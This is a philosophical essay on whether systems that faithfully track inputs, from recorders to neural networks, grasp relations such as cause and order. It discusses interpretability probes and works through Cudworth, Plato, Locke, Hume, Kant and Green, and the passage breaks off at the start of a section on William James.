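# Whether systems that faithfully track inputs grasp the relations among them

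## What it means to track inputs and to grasp relations

Cameras, thermometers, eyes and trained neural networks all change their internal states when something in front of them changes. Philosophers of mind and epistemologists, who study knowledge, have asked since at least the seventeenth century whether a system that does this, however faithfully, thereby understands how the things in front of it are related, such as which causes which, which is part of which, which came first, and what a thing is for. Researchers can now also study the question experimentally, because they can read and change the numbers inside an artificial network.

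### Tracking

A system tracks a feature when its states vary reliably with that feature. The height of the column in a thermometer tracks temperature, since it rises as the air warms and falls as it cools. A digital camera tracks millions of features at once, because each of its light-sensitive cells gives a reading that rises with the brightness of one spot in the scene. A system can track a feature without doing anything with the reading, and without having been designed at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the examples of rings in a tree stump, whose number increases with the tree's age, and smoke, which occurs with fire. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation", note that on the most permissive usage a person's heart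 rate represents her excitement.

Reliable tracking depends on background conditions. A tree adds one ring a year in ordinary weather, but in a very bad year it may add none. A system that tracks a feature in one setting can therefore stop tracking it in another, even if nothing inside the system has changed.

Tracking also leaves no room for error. Given the right background, smoke in a forest guarantees that there was fire, whereas a thought that there is a fire can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same contrast between Colleen's spots, which entail that she has measles, and the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which does not. Baker and colleagues describe someone who puts on prismatic glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, and who at first reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her visual states carry exactly as much information about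 where things are as they did before. If covariation were the only measure, she would have made no mistake, but she plainly has.

### Relations, and what it is to grasp one

A relation is a way that two or more things, called its relata, stand to each other. Some of the relations in a bicycle are causal. The rider's foot pushes the pedal, the pedal turns the crank, the crank pulls the chain and the chain turns the rear wheel. Other relations are between parts and wholes. The spokes are part of the wheel, and the wheel is part of the bicycle. Events can also be related in time. When the rider brakes, the lever moves before the pads touch the rim. The bell is related to its purpose, which is to warn people, even if nobody rings it for years.

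A film of the bicycle in motion tracks the colour and position of every visible part, frame by frame. Suppose the bicycle has a fixed gear, so that the pedals and rear wheel always turn together. The pedals drive the wheel on the way up a hill, but the wheel drives the pedals on the way down if the rider lets her legs go slack. The same parts turn in the same ratio, but the causal relation between them has reversed. No individual pixel has the function of recording the direction of that relation. It is disputed whether the film still contains the relation in the whole pattern of its pixels, including those that show the slope and the position of the rider's legs.

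As a working definition, grasping a relation means having a state that stands for the relation itself and using it correctly across new relata. New relata matter because memorised facts can look like understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* mentions a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but seems to understand very little. By contrast, the car mechanic in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) can make sense of an engine she has never seen and anticipate which changes in one part will alter another. Philosophers disagree about what else grasping requires and how to make "stands for" exact, but most would accept the mechanic as a clear case.

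### Two lamps

A simple example helps distinguish three things that are easy to confuse. Two lamps sit side by side. The left one flashes, and a second later the right one does. A recorder pulls a paper strip past a pen, which writes L when the left lamp flashes and R when the right one does.

The left flash came before the right one, and their order would have been the same without a recorder in the room.

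The marks in the record are also ordered, with the L an inch further along the strip than the R. By tracking the flashes, the recorder turned their order in time into an order in space, which is a relation among the system's own states.

A state that stands for "before" would be a separate part of the system, one that registers that one event preceded another and could do so for a different pair of events. The strip has an L, an R and a gap between them. The gap is a feature of the paper, much as the one-second interval was a feature of the lamps' timing, and nothing on the paper need stand for it.

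A state can also stand for an order without copying it. For example, the sentence "The right lamp flashed after the left" stands for the order in which the lamps flashed, although it mentions them in the opposite order.

Psychologists and philosophers have made this point about experience for nearly two centuries. The best-known version is William James's, from 1890: "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession". Hoerl (2013), in *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself*, collects half a dozen variants and warns that the slogan covers three quite different arguments, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a single settled result. He also takes a useful example from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, about a listener who hears *do* and then *re*. If an echo of *do* merely lingered while *re* sounded, she would hear a chord, so having both items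 present at once is not enough to experience one as earlier than the other.

The order in the record can still be useful. If a small reading device runs along the strip and rings a bell whenever it meets an L before an R, the gap in the paper affects what happens. Baker and colleagues report that philosophers call a format "iconic", and machine-learning researchers call it "equivariant", when it preserves relations in the world as relations among internal states, and that both groups see this as one way to make information usable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a circuit that compares two inputs in a sense represents the relation of sameness. It tests this claim by asking whether the state in question carries the information, whether the system uses it, and whether the state could misrepresent. The strip reader does tolerably well by that standard,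 but it cannot tell which of two footsteps came first.

### How researchers look inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation governed by a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train a language model, engineers feed it text and have it assign a probability to every candidate for the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the example "The best pet is a", after which a decent model gives "dog" and "cat" a high probability. The training procedure compares the prediction with the token that came next, computes a penalty for the error, and shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers don't write in rules about pets or about relations such as "before".

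The training goal therefore leaves open how a network meets it. A network could do well on some text by something close to counting which words follow which, or by forming internal states that correspond to things and the connections among them. Beckmann and Queloz think both kinds of mechanism occur, often within the same model, which is a reason to ask whether a particular model grasps a particular relation rather than whether "AI understands".

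Current language models are transformers. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) describes how they process text. The model divides the text into tokens, gives each token an initial vector (a list of numbers), and updates these vectors through a sequence of layers. The vector computed for one token at one layer is called an activation. At each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token's vector supplies a "key", which determines whether a later token draws on it, and a "value", which is the information the later token receives. In "The left lamp flashed, then the right", the activation for "right" can, after a few layers, depend on "left" and "then".

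Activations track the text almost by construction, because they are computed from it. Researchers have three main tools for studying the interesting questions that follow.

A linear probe tests whether a very simple readout can recover a quantity from a model's activations. To look for "left came first", a researcher would run thousands of sentences about the lamps through the model, collect the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum that separates the left-first sentences from the others. She would then test the same weighted sum on sentences she had held back. Baker and colleagues point out that the signal leaving the retina already contains the information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. The probe is deliberately simple because a sufficiently elaborate readout could identify the object from that signal by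 doing most of that processing itself. A linear probe's success therefore shows that the information is present in a fairly accessible form, but its failure doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be present in some other form.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the possibility that a successful probe picks up information the network itself never uses. Researchers can test for this with a causal intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the model's answers change as their hypothesis predicts. In one example from the same paper, a researcher edits the model's state for "these" from plural to singular and checks whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples" as a continuation. If it does, she has evidence that the model uses the state. *Representation in large language models* (2025) counts a state as a representation only if the wider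 system exploits the information and the state helps produce the behaviour.

Interventions can also distinguish a model's state for a relation from its states for the things related. Qin and colleagues gave models a short text such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and a second text with the same structure about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They then replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve". If a model stores the relation as a label on the daughter ("has mother Daisy"), the label should be copied along with Eve's activations, and the model should answer that Eve's mother is Daisy. Instead, the models answered as if her mother were Alice, which is what we would expect if they keep the relation separate from the names. This result is much more informative than a high score on questions about families, though it bears only on the kinds of relation and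 text that the experimenters tried.

An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ in kind from those in training. New examples of the familiar kind are a weaker check, because a network may rely on any regularity that holds throughout that kind. If a network were trained only on sentences that mention the earlier flash first, "mentioned first" would serve it as well as "happened first", and no new sentence of that sort could reveal the difference. "The right lamp flashed after the left" could, because it mentions the later flash first. Qin and colleagues ran a mild test of this kind by replacing ordinary names with random three-letter strings. Models with more than roughly ten billion parameters still inferred relationships that the text had not stated. The names were new, but the word "daughter" and the sentence patterns were still ordinary, so the result shows that the models can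 transfer to new names but leaves open whether they can do the same in unfamiliar situations.

### Two opposed answers

One view is that grasping relations requires something more than tracking inputs. More pixels or a longer strip of paper would let a system track more, but no amount of tracking would be enough for it to grasp "before" or "because of". Some further power or structure has to supply the relation. Ralph Cudworth, a seventeenth-century English philosopher, held a view of this sort and argued for it with the example of a watch placed before a mirror, an eye and a mind.

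The other answer is that rich enough tracking is grasp. A relation is itself a feature of the world, so the definition of tracking allows a system to track "before" as well as lamps. On this view, a system grasps a relation if its states vary reliably with that relation across a wide enough range of things, and if those states govern what it does. The strip reader therefore has some grasp, though far less than the mechanic, while a defender of the first answer will say it has none.

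How far experiments can settle whether grasping relations requires more than tracking inputs depends on what the extra ingredient is supposed to do. Some versions of the view that more is required imply that a system with tracking alone will fail when the things being related are new, which can be tested. Other versions are compatible with the system never failing at anything, so test scores can't refute them.

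Whether the system is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be it, is a separate question from whether it grasps a relation. People often have a vivid sense of understanding things they barely understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the psychologist Frank Keil's finding that we commonly think we understand how moving the pedals propels a bicycle and are often wrong. It also reports the philosopher Henk de Regt's argument that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The lamps also suggest that consciousness and grasp are separate, since a person can be fully conscious of each flash and fail to notice which came first. Some philosophers may still hold that nothing stands for anything except in a conscious mind, which would mean that a system without consciousness could not grasp a relation. They would need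 a separate argument for that, since the working definition covers only what a state stands for and how the system uses it.

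## Cudworth's argument from the mirror, the eye and the watch

Ralph Cudworth (1618–1688) spent most of his working life at the University of Cambridge, where he became Master of Christ's College in 1654. Historians usually count him among the Cambridge Platonists, seventeenth-century philosophers and theologians who drew heavily on Plato. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ralph Cudworth* (2021), he published only one philosophical work in his lifetime. The argument about the watch comes from another book, *A Treatise Concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality*, first published in 1731.

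Cudworth's larger concern was morality. He wanted to refute Protagoras, the ancient Greek who made each person the measure of truth, and his contemporary Thomas Hobbes, who in Cudworth's reading made right and wrong depend on convention and command. Cudworth thought that moral good and evil are relational, so if relations were fictions, morality would be a fiction too. In Book IV he therefore tries to show that the mind has ideas of relations that do not come from the senses but are still true of the world.

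Cudworth's "relative ideas" include cause, effect, means, end, order, proportion, likeness, equality, whole and part. He thinks people wrongly trace these ideas to the senses because they usually have them while looking at or listening to something. This confuses the occasion of a thought with what produces it, like supposing that a knock at the door lifts someone out of her chair because she gets up when she hears it.

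### The mirror and the eye

Cudworth argues in chapter I that if knowing something were only a matter of receiving its form from outside, there would be no reason why a looking-glass should not understand what it reflects, or why animals, some of which have sharper senses than ours, should lack logic and mathematics. Pasanek (2012) includes the passage in *The Mind is a Metaphor*, a collection of historical metaphors for the mind.

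Chapter II poses the challenge as a comparison of a mirror, a living eye, and a mind joined to that eye. Cudworth argues that a mirror and an eye placed before the same objects receive the same impressions. Like Descartes, he took light to be the pressure of tiny round particles, which push on glass and eye alike. As evidence, he notes that anyone who looks at the objects in the mirror sees the same images as when looking at them directly. He concludes that the bodily part of the eye is just another mirror.

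The mirror and the eye receive the same impressions, but the mirror sees nothing, so Cudworth concludes that the difference must come from a power in the one who sees. He says the eye differs from the mirror only in being aware of what affects it.

### What the mind adds

Cudworth next puts a watch in front of the mirror and the eye. He lets the eye inspect every part in turn, inside and out. The eye perceives colours, shapes, bumps, hollows, engravings and movements, all of which the mirror also reflects.

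The mind then compares the parts. It notices that the spring is the source of all the motion. A chain carries this motion to the fusee, a grooved cone that evens out the pull as the spring runs down. The balance swings and regulates the wheels, which pass the motion along. The dial is a circle divided into equal parts, and the hand crosses equal distances in equal times. In making these comparisons, the mind forms within itself the ideas of cause and effect, means and end, before and after, equality, proportion, sign and thing signified, and whole and part. Cudworth says the eye perceives none of these, because none has a colour or a shape.

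He thinks we can't understand what a watch is without these ideas. A jumble of the same silver, brass and steel would not be a watch. The materials have to form parts of the right shapes, arranged so that together they produce one steady motion that measures time. Strictly speaking, then, the eye sees only the coloured surfaces of something that the mind understands to be a watch.

The mirror and the eye receive the same impressions, but only the eye is conscious of them. The mind differs from the eye because it also grasps how things are related. The eye is fully aware of the watch's spring and wheels but does not grasp that the spring drives the wheels. So Cudworth would agree that being conscious of things is not enough for grasping the relations among them.

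Cudworth doesn't ask whether grasping relations requires consciousness, because in his example the mind always works on what a conscious eye has seen. His wider system does include a force that works towards ends without awareness, which he called "plastic nature". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he supposed that God uses it to regulate living things and keep the physical world in order. But Cudworth called it only a shadowy imitation of understanding, so he probably wouldn't have credited it with a grasp of relations.

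Cudworth describes the mind's work as a kind of gathering up. He compares sense to a narrow telescope that shows the moon piece by piece and leaves the observer to draw the map. But this analogy understates how far sense falls short in his argument. A wider telescope would show the whole moon at once, and a mirror already reflects the whole face of the watch. If the mirror and the eye still fail to grasp the relations, they must lack more than a view of all the parts together.

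### Testing the premises

The argument has seven steps:

1. Whatever the mind receives from an outside object reaches it through the senses.
2. The senses receive from the object only what a mirror receives, which is colours, shapes and motions.
3. Cause, equality, order and other relations are not colours, shapes or motions.
4. So the mind does not receive its ideas of relations from outside objects.
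5. The mind does have these ideas, since it could not understand a watch without them.
6. Any idea that the mind does not receive from outside comes from its own innate activity.
7. So the mind's ideas of relations come from its own innate activity.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute as it stands, but Cudworth adds that sense must be conscious of whatever it passes on. It's not obvious why, since a pattern in what someone sees might influence her thinking even if she never notices it. Cudworth criticised Descartes for assuming that all the soul's activity is conscious, so he had some reason to allow for this possibility.

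Shapes and motions already involve relations, which is a difficulty for premise 2. A triangle is three lines that meet in a certain way. A bump sticks out from whatever surrounds it. The hand of the watch moves only if it is in one place and later in another. Cudworth says the eye perceives the hand's motion but has no idea of before and after, and it is hard to see how the eye could perceive the motion without receiving at least an order of positions.

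His best reply comes from his discussion of a white triangle in chapter III. The eye takes in the white, triangular thing all at once and "confusedly", and the mind then separates the whiteness from the triangularity and asks what each is. By the same reasoning, an arrangement could affect the eye without giving it an idea of arrangement, just as the lamp recorder's marks were in order although nothing on the strip stood for "before". But then Cudworth would no longer be claiming that relations are missing from what the eye receives.

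Premise 3 has a similar ambiguity. Equality isn't a patch of the watch that anyone could point to, so the image in the mirror contains no picture of it. But someone could still tell from the image whether the divisions on the dial are equal. If the watchmaker shifted one mark, the image would change as well, and someone could find the uneven gap by measuring the image.

Causes are different, because the same visible motion can have different causes, as with the fixed-gear bicycle. The reflection could look exactly the same if a hidden motor were turning both the wheels and the spring. Purposes are different too, since a jeweller with no interest in the time could make an ornament that looked just like the watch. That relations have no colour or shape is therefore a poor reason to think that equality, symmetry and proportion are absent from the image. There is a much better case that cause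 and purpose are absent, but it depends on the possibility of two mechanisms that look alike and work differently, which Cudworth doesn't discuss.

The conclusion that relative ideas are innate depends on premise 6. Suppose we grant that comparing is something the mind does and that no object can do it for us. A child who lays one stick beside another to find the longer one is doing the comparing herself, but she may have learned how by watching her brother. That the mind must act shows only that it contributes something, which could be a learned way of comparing or an inborn idea.

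Cudworth's notion of innateness is fairly modest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the mind contains its ideas "virtually and potentially", meaning it has the power to form them when something prompts it. On this view, no baby is born thinking about causes. This is more believable than the view that babies are born with ready-made ideas, but harder to distinguish from the view that they are born able to learn about causes. John Locke made the same complaint about innate ideas in general.

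Cudworth argues that comparing the things we see with one another is not enough to judge which is closer to perfect. Under a microscope, even the most carefully drawn triangle has uneven lines and blunt corners. If we could only compare two drawn triangles with each other, we could tell that they differ but not which is worse, because the difference is the same in both directions. To judge that, we need a standard, and since no triangle we have seen is perfect, Cudworth infers that the standard comes from the mind.

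This is a good argument that comparison alone does not explain such judgements, but a weaker one that the standard is innate. A carpenter can tell which of two boards is straighter by stretching a string along each and looking for gaps, and he might form the idea of a perfectly straight edge by imagining a board that leaves no gap. Cudworth also predicts that an adult newly created by God would prefer a perfect sphere to a lumpy one at first sight. That may be true, but an inborn liking for regular shapes would explain the preference without an inborn idea of a sphere.

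### The eye's objection and the reality of relations

Cudworth imagines how the eye would reply if it could argue with the mind. The eye would insist that there are no causes or order in the watch. It would argue that everything the mind knows about the watch came through the eye, which faithfully passed on all that it received, so the mind must have deceived itself. The eye would then call the mirror as a witness, since no causes or order appear there either.

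Cudworth accepts the eye's testimony about what it has received, so he takes its denial to confirm that relations do not come in through the senses. But he calls the eye "no Competent Judge" of what is real, because it is too limited to comprehend relations.

The same limitation undermines the half of the testimony he accepts. If the eye can't recognise relations, it would report finding none whether or not they were in what it passed on, so its denial is no evidence for step 4. Similarly, a messenger who can't read Greek can't tell us whether the Greek letter she delivered mentioned a debt.

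Cudworth has better grounds for saying that relations are real. He points to skill, which deals entirely with the proportions of things and their fitness to one another and to some end. If these relations were fictions, it wouldn't matter what anyone did to bring about a result, and everyone would be equally skilled. But skilled people get results that others can't.

In his most memorable example, an enemy agent persuades an army's common soldiers that order is a mere notion their commanders invented to keep them obedient. The soldiers abandon their ranks, and a much smaller force that has kept its own order destroys them. He makes the same point about a house, which has the same stone, brick, timber and glass as a heap of rubble. It is a house because these materials are arranged into rooms, stairs and windows that suit the people who live there. Cudworth says that no one in his right mind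 thinks a palace is less real than a pile of rubbish because its nature consists partly of relations.

These examples are persuasive about the reality of relations, but they make it harder to believe that we can't perceive relations through the senses. Anything that has effects may have effects on an eye, and an army in ranks looks different from a crowd. Cudworth has a stronger example in the commonwealth, whose members may live far apart. We can see the people, he says, but not the bond that unites them, which is their consent to live under the same government and laws. The visible arrangement of people may not distinguish a citizen from a foreign visitor standing beside him. But we could still learn a good deal about who belongs from what people say and do over time.

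Cudworth also has to explain why ideas that come from within the mind should fit a watch outside it. His answer is that God made both the mind and nature, and both reflect his wisdom, so the mind recognises in things an order it is already equipped to understand. Someone who rejects this theology but keeps the innate ideas needs another explanation of the fit, such as the one Immanuel Kant later tried to give. The fit is much less surprising if we acquire our ideas of relations from things that are related.

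### The brute, the musician and the printed book

Cudworth supports his conclusion with several cases in which two observers receive the same impressions but only one of them understands. He says that an animal that saw every part of a palace, inside and out, would still have no idea of a house, and that when a man and an animal hear the same piece of music, only the man hears harmony. He reports no observations of animals to support this, and it would take experiments to find out whether they are limited in this way.

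If Cudworth is right about the animals, two observers can receive the same thing while only one of them understands it, so the observers must differ in some way. The comparison doesn't show how that difference arose, and his next case shows why this matters.

Cudworth compares a trained musician with someone who has no "acquired Skill". The musician is enraptured by a fine composition in many parts, while the untrained listener might be happier with a country bagpipe or a single fiddle. Cudworth explains this by saying that the music awakens the musician's inward "anticipations" of the art. The comparison supports his case that hearing is more than reception, but it weakens his case for innateness, because he attributes the difference between the listeners to acquired skill. He reasons in exactly the same way when he compares a man with an animal, yet there he concludes that the man has something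 inborn. This pattern of reasoning can't establish that the difference is innate, since it leads to learned skill in the musician's case.

A defender of Cudworth could reply that training only develops a capacity that every human being has and every animal lacks. Cudworth suggests something like this when he compares the musician's response to that of a string on a viol (a bowed instrument), which vibrates when someone plucks a string tuned to the same note on another viol nearby. He attributed this to a living principle in nature, but we now know that sound waves move the second string. The comparison suits either account of the musician, because someone had to tune the string. We may well be born with a capacity for harmony, but we would need other evidence for it, such as a comparison of infants with young animals that had heard the same sounds.

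Cudworth's last case is a printed book. An animal or an illiterate person sees lines of ink on white paper. A reader of the same page reads about the sun, the stars and theorems of geometry. He also corrects the misprints and often learns something new.

The misprints are the best evidence in the chapter that understanding goes beyond the present input. A mirror would reproduce a misspelled word exactly, but a reader can correct it. He can't have got the right spelling from this page, which has the wrong one, so he must be judging the page by a standard he brought with him. But he learned to spell, largely from other pages. The example shows that his understanding contains more than this page gave him. To show that part of it is innate, Cudworth would have to show that it contains more than all the pages, teachers and conversations of the reader's life could have given him, and the example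 falls far short of that.

### The argument in Plato's *Theaetetus*

Much of Cudworth's argument goes back to Plato's *Theaetetus* (about 369 BC). Theaetetus, a young mathematician, proposes that knowledge is perception, and Socrates gives his final reply at 184–186. He begins by getting Theaetetus to agree that we perceive through our eyes and ears rather than by them. He says it would be strange if our senses sat inside us like the soldiers in the wooden horse at Troy, with no single power in which they all came together.

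Socrates then claims that we can't perceive through one sense what we perceive through another. Yet we can think about a colour and a sound together. We can think that both exist, that each is the same as itself and different from the other, and that they are two. We can't see or hear that they are different, because we can't see a sound or hear a colour. We would use the tongue to find out whether they were bitter, but Theaetetus can't name any organ for sameness, difference or number, and he concludes that the soul examines these by itself.

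This argument avoids Cudworth's trouble with pictures. One of the two things we are comparing never reaches the eye, so the argument doesn't depend on the claim that difference has no colour or shape. The argument is less straightforward when both things come through the same sense. Socrates says that we feel hardness and softness by touch, but that the soul has to compare them to judge that they are opposites. His reason seems to be that terms such as "opposite" and "different" apply to sounds and colours as well as textures, so they can't belong to any one sense. Shape is an awkward case for this reasoning, since we can both see and feel that a coin is round.

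F. M. Cornford thought Plato was pointing in this passage to the Forms, the unchanging objects, such as Likeness itself, that he elsewhere treats as the proper objects of knowledge. On this reading, we can judge that two things are alike only because the mind is acquainted with Likeness through thought. Cooper, in *Plato on Sense-Perception and Knowledge (Theaetetus 184-186)*, replies that the passage is about judging whether terms like "alike" apply to particular things, and that Plato never asks how we come to have the terms. He points out that, according to Theaetetus, the mind judges good and bad by weighing the past and present against the future. That is a sensible way to judge a particular action, but a very odd way to become acquainted with an unchanging Form.

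If Cooper is right, the passage supports Cudworth's claim that comparing is the mind's own work, but not his claim about innateness. Socrates even says that animals and people have sensations from birth, whereas the ability to reflect on them comes slowly and with difficulty, through education. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* summarizes the passage in a way closer to Cudworth's view, saying that the mind uses concepts it could not have acquired through the senses. But it adds that Plato never explicitly connects these concepts with the Forms, and that his list of them includes "not-being", for which there is no Form.

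Cooper also finds that Plato wavers over whether perception is bare awareness or awareness together with simple labels such as "red" and "hard". But to recognise a colour as red, we seem to need to find it similar to some colours we remember and different from others. Cudworth's eye raises the same difficulty. If the eye is merely aware of colours without recognising them, it can't report what it has received. If it can recognise a colour as red, it is already comparing one thing with another, which Cudworth said only the mind could do.

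## Later philosophers on whether relations are received or made

Someone who watches the left lamp flash and then the right one receives two impressions, which raises the question of what must be added to them to give her the idea of "before". Cudworth thought the mind supplies this idea from within. Over the next two centuries, John Locke, David Hume, Immanuel Kant, T. H. Green and William James gave five other answers, several in direct reply to one another.

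### Comparing what experience supplies

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), argues that all our ideas come from experience, including both what we sense and what we notice about our own minds at work. Relations seem to be a problem for this view, since they have no colour or sound. Locke replies that the mind can consider one thing alongside another, and that it gets a further set of ideas "from their comparison one with another" (*Of Relation*). For example, we can think of Caius as a man without thinking of anyone else, but when we call him a husband, we are also thinking of a wife.

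Locke notes that we can have a clear idea of a relation and only a vague idea of the things related. He knew that one of the two cassowaries in St James's Park had laid the egg the other hatched from, so he had a clear idea of their relation as parent and chick, although he had only a hazy idea of what a cassowary was.

He explains cause in the same way. We observe that wax regularly turns liquid when we heat it, so we call the heat the cause and the liquidity the effect.

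Locke agrees with Cudworth that comparing is something the mind does. He even says that relations are not contained in things but are added to them. But he denies that this mental activity implies innate ideas.

Comparison explains our idea of length much better than our idea of cause. We see the flame, and then we see the wax melt. By comparing the two, we can tell that the flame came first and that they were close together, but not that the flame made the wax melt. When Locke says we observe heat producing liquidity, he already assumes the idea of cause that he wanted to explain.

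James later raised a difficulty that applies even to simple relations. He argued that if we received two things separately and then compared them, we could discover only that they differed. We would have no reason to call one difference an order in time and another a distance in space. To find that the left lamp flashed first, we would have to receive the flashes as already belonging to one stretch of time.

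### Habit

Hume, in *Of the Understanding*, the first book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), divides everything in the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations and emotions as we first have them, and ideas are the fainter images we use in thinking. He thinks every idea derives from an impression, so in the section *Of the idea of necessary connexion* he must find the impression that gave us the idea of one thing making another happen, if we really have that idea.

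In *Of knowledge and probability*, Hume lists seven kinds of relation: resemblance, identity, relations of time and place, proportion in quantity or number, degrees of a quality, contrariety, and causation. He sorts these into two classes. Relations in the first depend only on the ideas we compare. As long as our idea of a triangle stays the same, its angles must add up to two right angles. Relations in the second can change while the ideas stay the same, as when someone moves two objects further apart. Hume puts causation in the second class. The equality of the divisions on Cudworth's dial would fall into the first class, and the spring's power over the wheels into the second.

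When one billiard ball rolls into another, we see the first reach the second and then the second move. However closely we look, we don't see anything that forces it to move. Watching a hundred more collisions reveals nothing new in any of them, but we come to expect the second ball to move as soon as we see the first one approaching. Hume says that we feel our thoughts being carried from one to the other, and that this feeling is the impression he was looking for. We then wrongly suppose that the necessity is in the balls.

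In Cudworth's imaginary debate, Hume is largely on the side of the eye. He agrees with both parties that no single view of the watch shows a cause, and he thinks the mind has misled itself about where the necessity lies. Some scholars read him more cautiously, as saying only that we can't know what powers objects have. He can still explain the skill that impressed Cudworth. A watchmaker succeeds because springs have regularly driven wheels and still do, and her habits of expectation match that regularity.

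Thomas Reid, Hume's Scottish contemporary, objected that day has always followed night, yet nobody thinks night causes day. Hume could answer that we have also learned what happens when a light comes near or goes away, and that this wider experience leads us to think the sun causes day.

It is harder for Hume to say what the feeling of expectation is a feeling of. If it is just a sensation that accompanies the change of thought, it's unclear why it should give us an idea of necessity when a tickle doesn't. If instead we feel the first thought make the second one come, then we perceive a cause in our own minds, which Hume says we can't do any more than we can perceive one among billiard balls.

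Hume explains some relations without appealing to habit. He says that five notes played on a flute give us the idea of time, which is not a sixth sound but comes from the way the notes appear to us. But the marks on the lamp recorder's strip also appeared one after another, and the recorder did not acquire an idea of time as a result. So Hume needs to explain how a mind notices the way its impressions arrive.

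### The house and the ship

Kant accepted that we have no impression of necessity, but he rejected Hume's assumption that we first observe which events follow which and then form habits. In the Second Analogy, a section of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argues that we need the concept of cause even to recognise that one event has followed another.

Kant compares looking over a house with watching a ship drift downstream. Someone who looks at the house from top to bottom sees the roof before the door, but she doesn't conclude that the roof existed first. When she watches the ship, she does conclude that it was upstream first and downstream later. Her perceptions come one after another in both cases, as do the frames of a film that pans down the house, so she can't learn from their sequence alone that the ship moved and the house did not.

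His argument can be reconstructed in six steps:

1. Our perceptions come one after another whether or not the thing we perceive is changing.
2. So the order of our perceptions doesn't by itself tell us that we are perceiving a change.
3. We can't find out by checking our perceptions against time itself, because we never perceive time apart from the things in it.
4. We could have looked at the parts of the house in a different order, but we could not have seen the ship downstream before we saw it upstream.
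5. So to perceive a change, we must take the order of our perceptions to be fixed by a rule.
6. A rule that makes one state follow from an earlier one is a rule of cause and effect, so we must have the concept of cause in order to perceive a change.

Kant agrees with Cudworth that the concept of cause comes from the understanding and not from the senses, but he disagrees about why it fits the world. Cudworth thought God had made our minds and nature to match. Kant thinks we could not experience a world of events without the concept, so everything we experience as an event must fit it. As a result, the concept gives us knowledge only of things as they appear to us, not of what he calls things in themselves.

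Kant's example is a house that we see bit by bit. We can take in a small house at a glance, but he could have made the same point with a palace that we must walk around.

The gap between steps 4 and 6 is a much more serious problem. In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), P. F. Strawson argued that Kant had confused two kinds of necessity. If the ship drifted downstream, and light from each position took the same time to reach the observer, then she had to see it upstream first. But it does not follow that the ship had to drift downstream. It could have dropped anchor, or a horse on the towpath could have pulled it upstream. Kant has shown that the order of her perceptions depends on the order of events, but his conclusion requires the events themselves to follow one another by a rule.

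A weaker version of the argument survives this objection. To tell that the ship is moving and the house is not, the observer needs to know something about how her perceptions depend on what she does. Her view of the house changes because she moves her eyes, but the ship moves past the trees on the far bank even when she keeps still. So perceiving change and understanding causes plausibly develop together. This is much less than Kant wanted to show, and it leaves open whether a baby could learn the difference by turning her head and noticing what happens.

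### A consciousness outside the series

Green, an Oxford philosopher who drew heavily on Kant, thought the mind must do far more than supply a few concepts. His main argument is in *Prolegomena to Ethics*, which A. C. Bradley edited and published after Green died in 1882.

Green distinguishes change from consciousness of change. We might say that a plant experiences a succession of changes in the air around it, but the plant isn't aware that one change came after another. For Green, no event in a series can be an awareness of the whole series, and neither can all the events taken together.

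In the lamp example, the left flash can't be the earlier of two unless there is a later one, but it is over by the time the right one happens. Green argues that if the two are to be related in someone's experience, something equally present to both must hold them together. It therefore can't be either flash, or a third event that comes after them. He concludes that a consciousness must unite the flashes and distinguish itself from them.

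Green then extends this from our experience of relations to relations in general. Locke had contrasted what is real with what the mind makes, and had counted relations among the things the mind makes. Green replies that if we took away everything relational from a thing, there would be nothing left to say about it. Even a simple sensation of red is what it is partly because it differs from other sensations. He concludes that relations must be real. But he also thinks that only something like a mind can join several things in a relation without merging them, so nature, as a single system of relations, must depend on a mind.

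This can't be the mind of any particular person, since the facts of nature didn't begin when somebody learned them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green*, Green believed in a single divine consciousness of which our minds are parts. In *Prolegomena to Ethics*, he compares how we gradually come to share its knowledge to reading, where we assume a sentence means something before we have worked out what.

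Of the five philosophers, Green is closest to Cudworth. He denies that feelings contain relations, and he explains the fit between thought and nature by a divine mind behind both. But he would not accept Cudworth's description of the eye, because he thinks a sensation with no relations at all would not be a fact for anyone.

His argument relies on an ambiguity in "equally present". A thought can be about two events without occurring at the same time as both. When the right lamp flashes, a person may remember the left one and think, "The left one was first." Her thought occurs after the left flash but is about both. Similarly, historians know the order of battles that ended centuries before they were born.

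Green anticipates the suggestion that earlier events might produce such a thought, and replies that events without consciousness can't cause consciousness because they can't explain it. This may be a real puzzle, but it would arise just as much for a single flash of pain, so it gives no special reason to bring in a uniting mind for relations.

The step from experience to nature is weaker still. Even if we can't think of two flashes as related without thinking of both together, it doesn't follow that two flashes in an empty room need a mind to put them in order.

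### Relations as something we feel

James agreed with Green that we can't think of things as related unless we think of them together, but he saw no need for a separate mind to bring them together. In *The Principles of Psychology*, he argued that Hume's followers and Kant's both wrongly assumed that experience comes in separate pieces. Hume's followers found no relations among the pieces and decided that most relations were fictions, while Kant's brought in a self to join the pieces.

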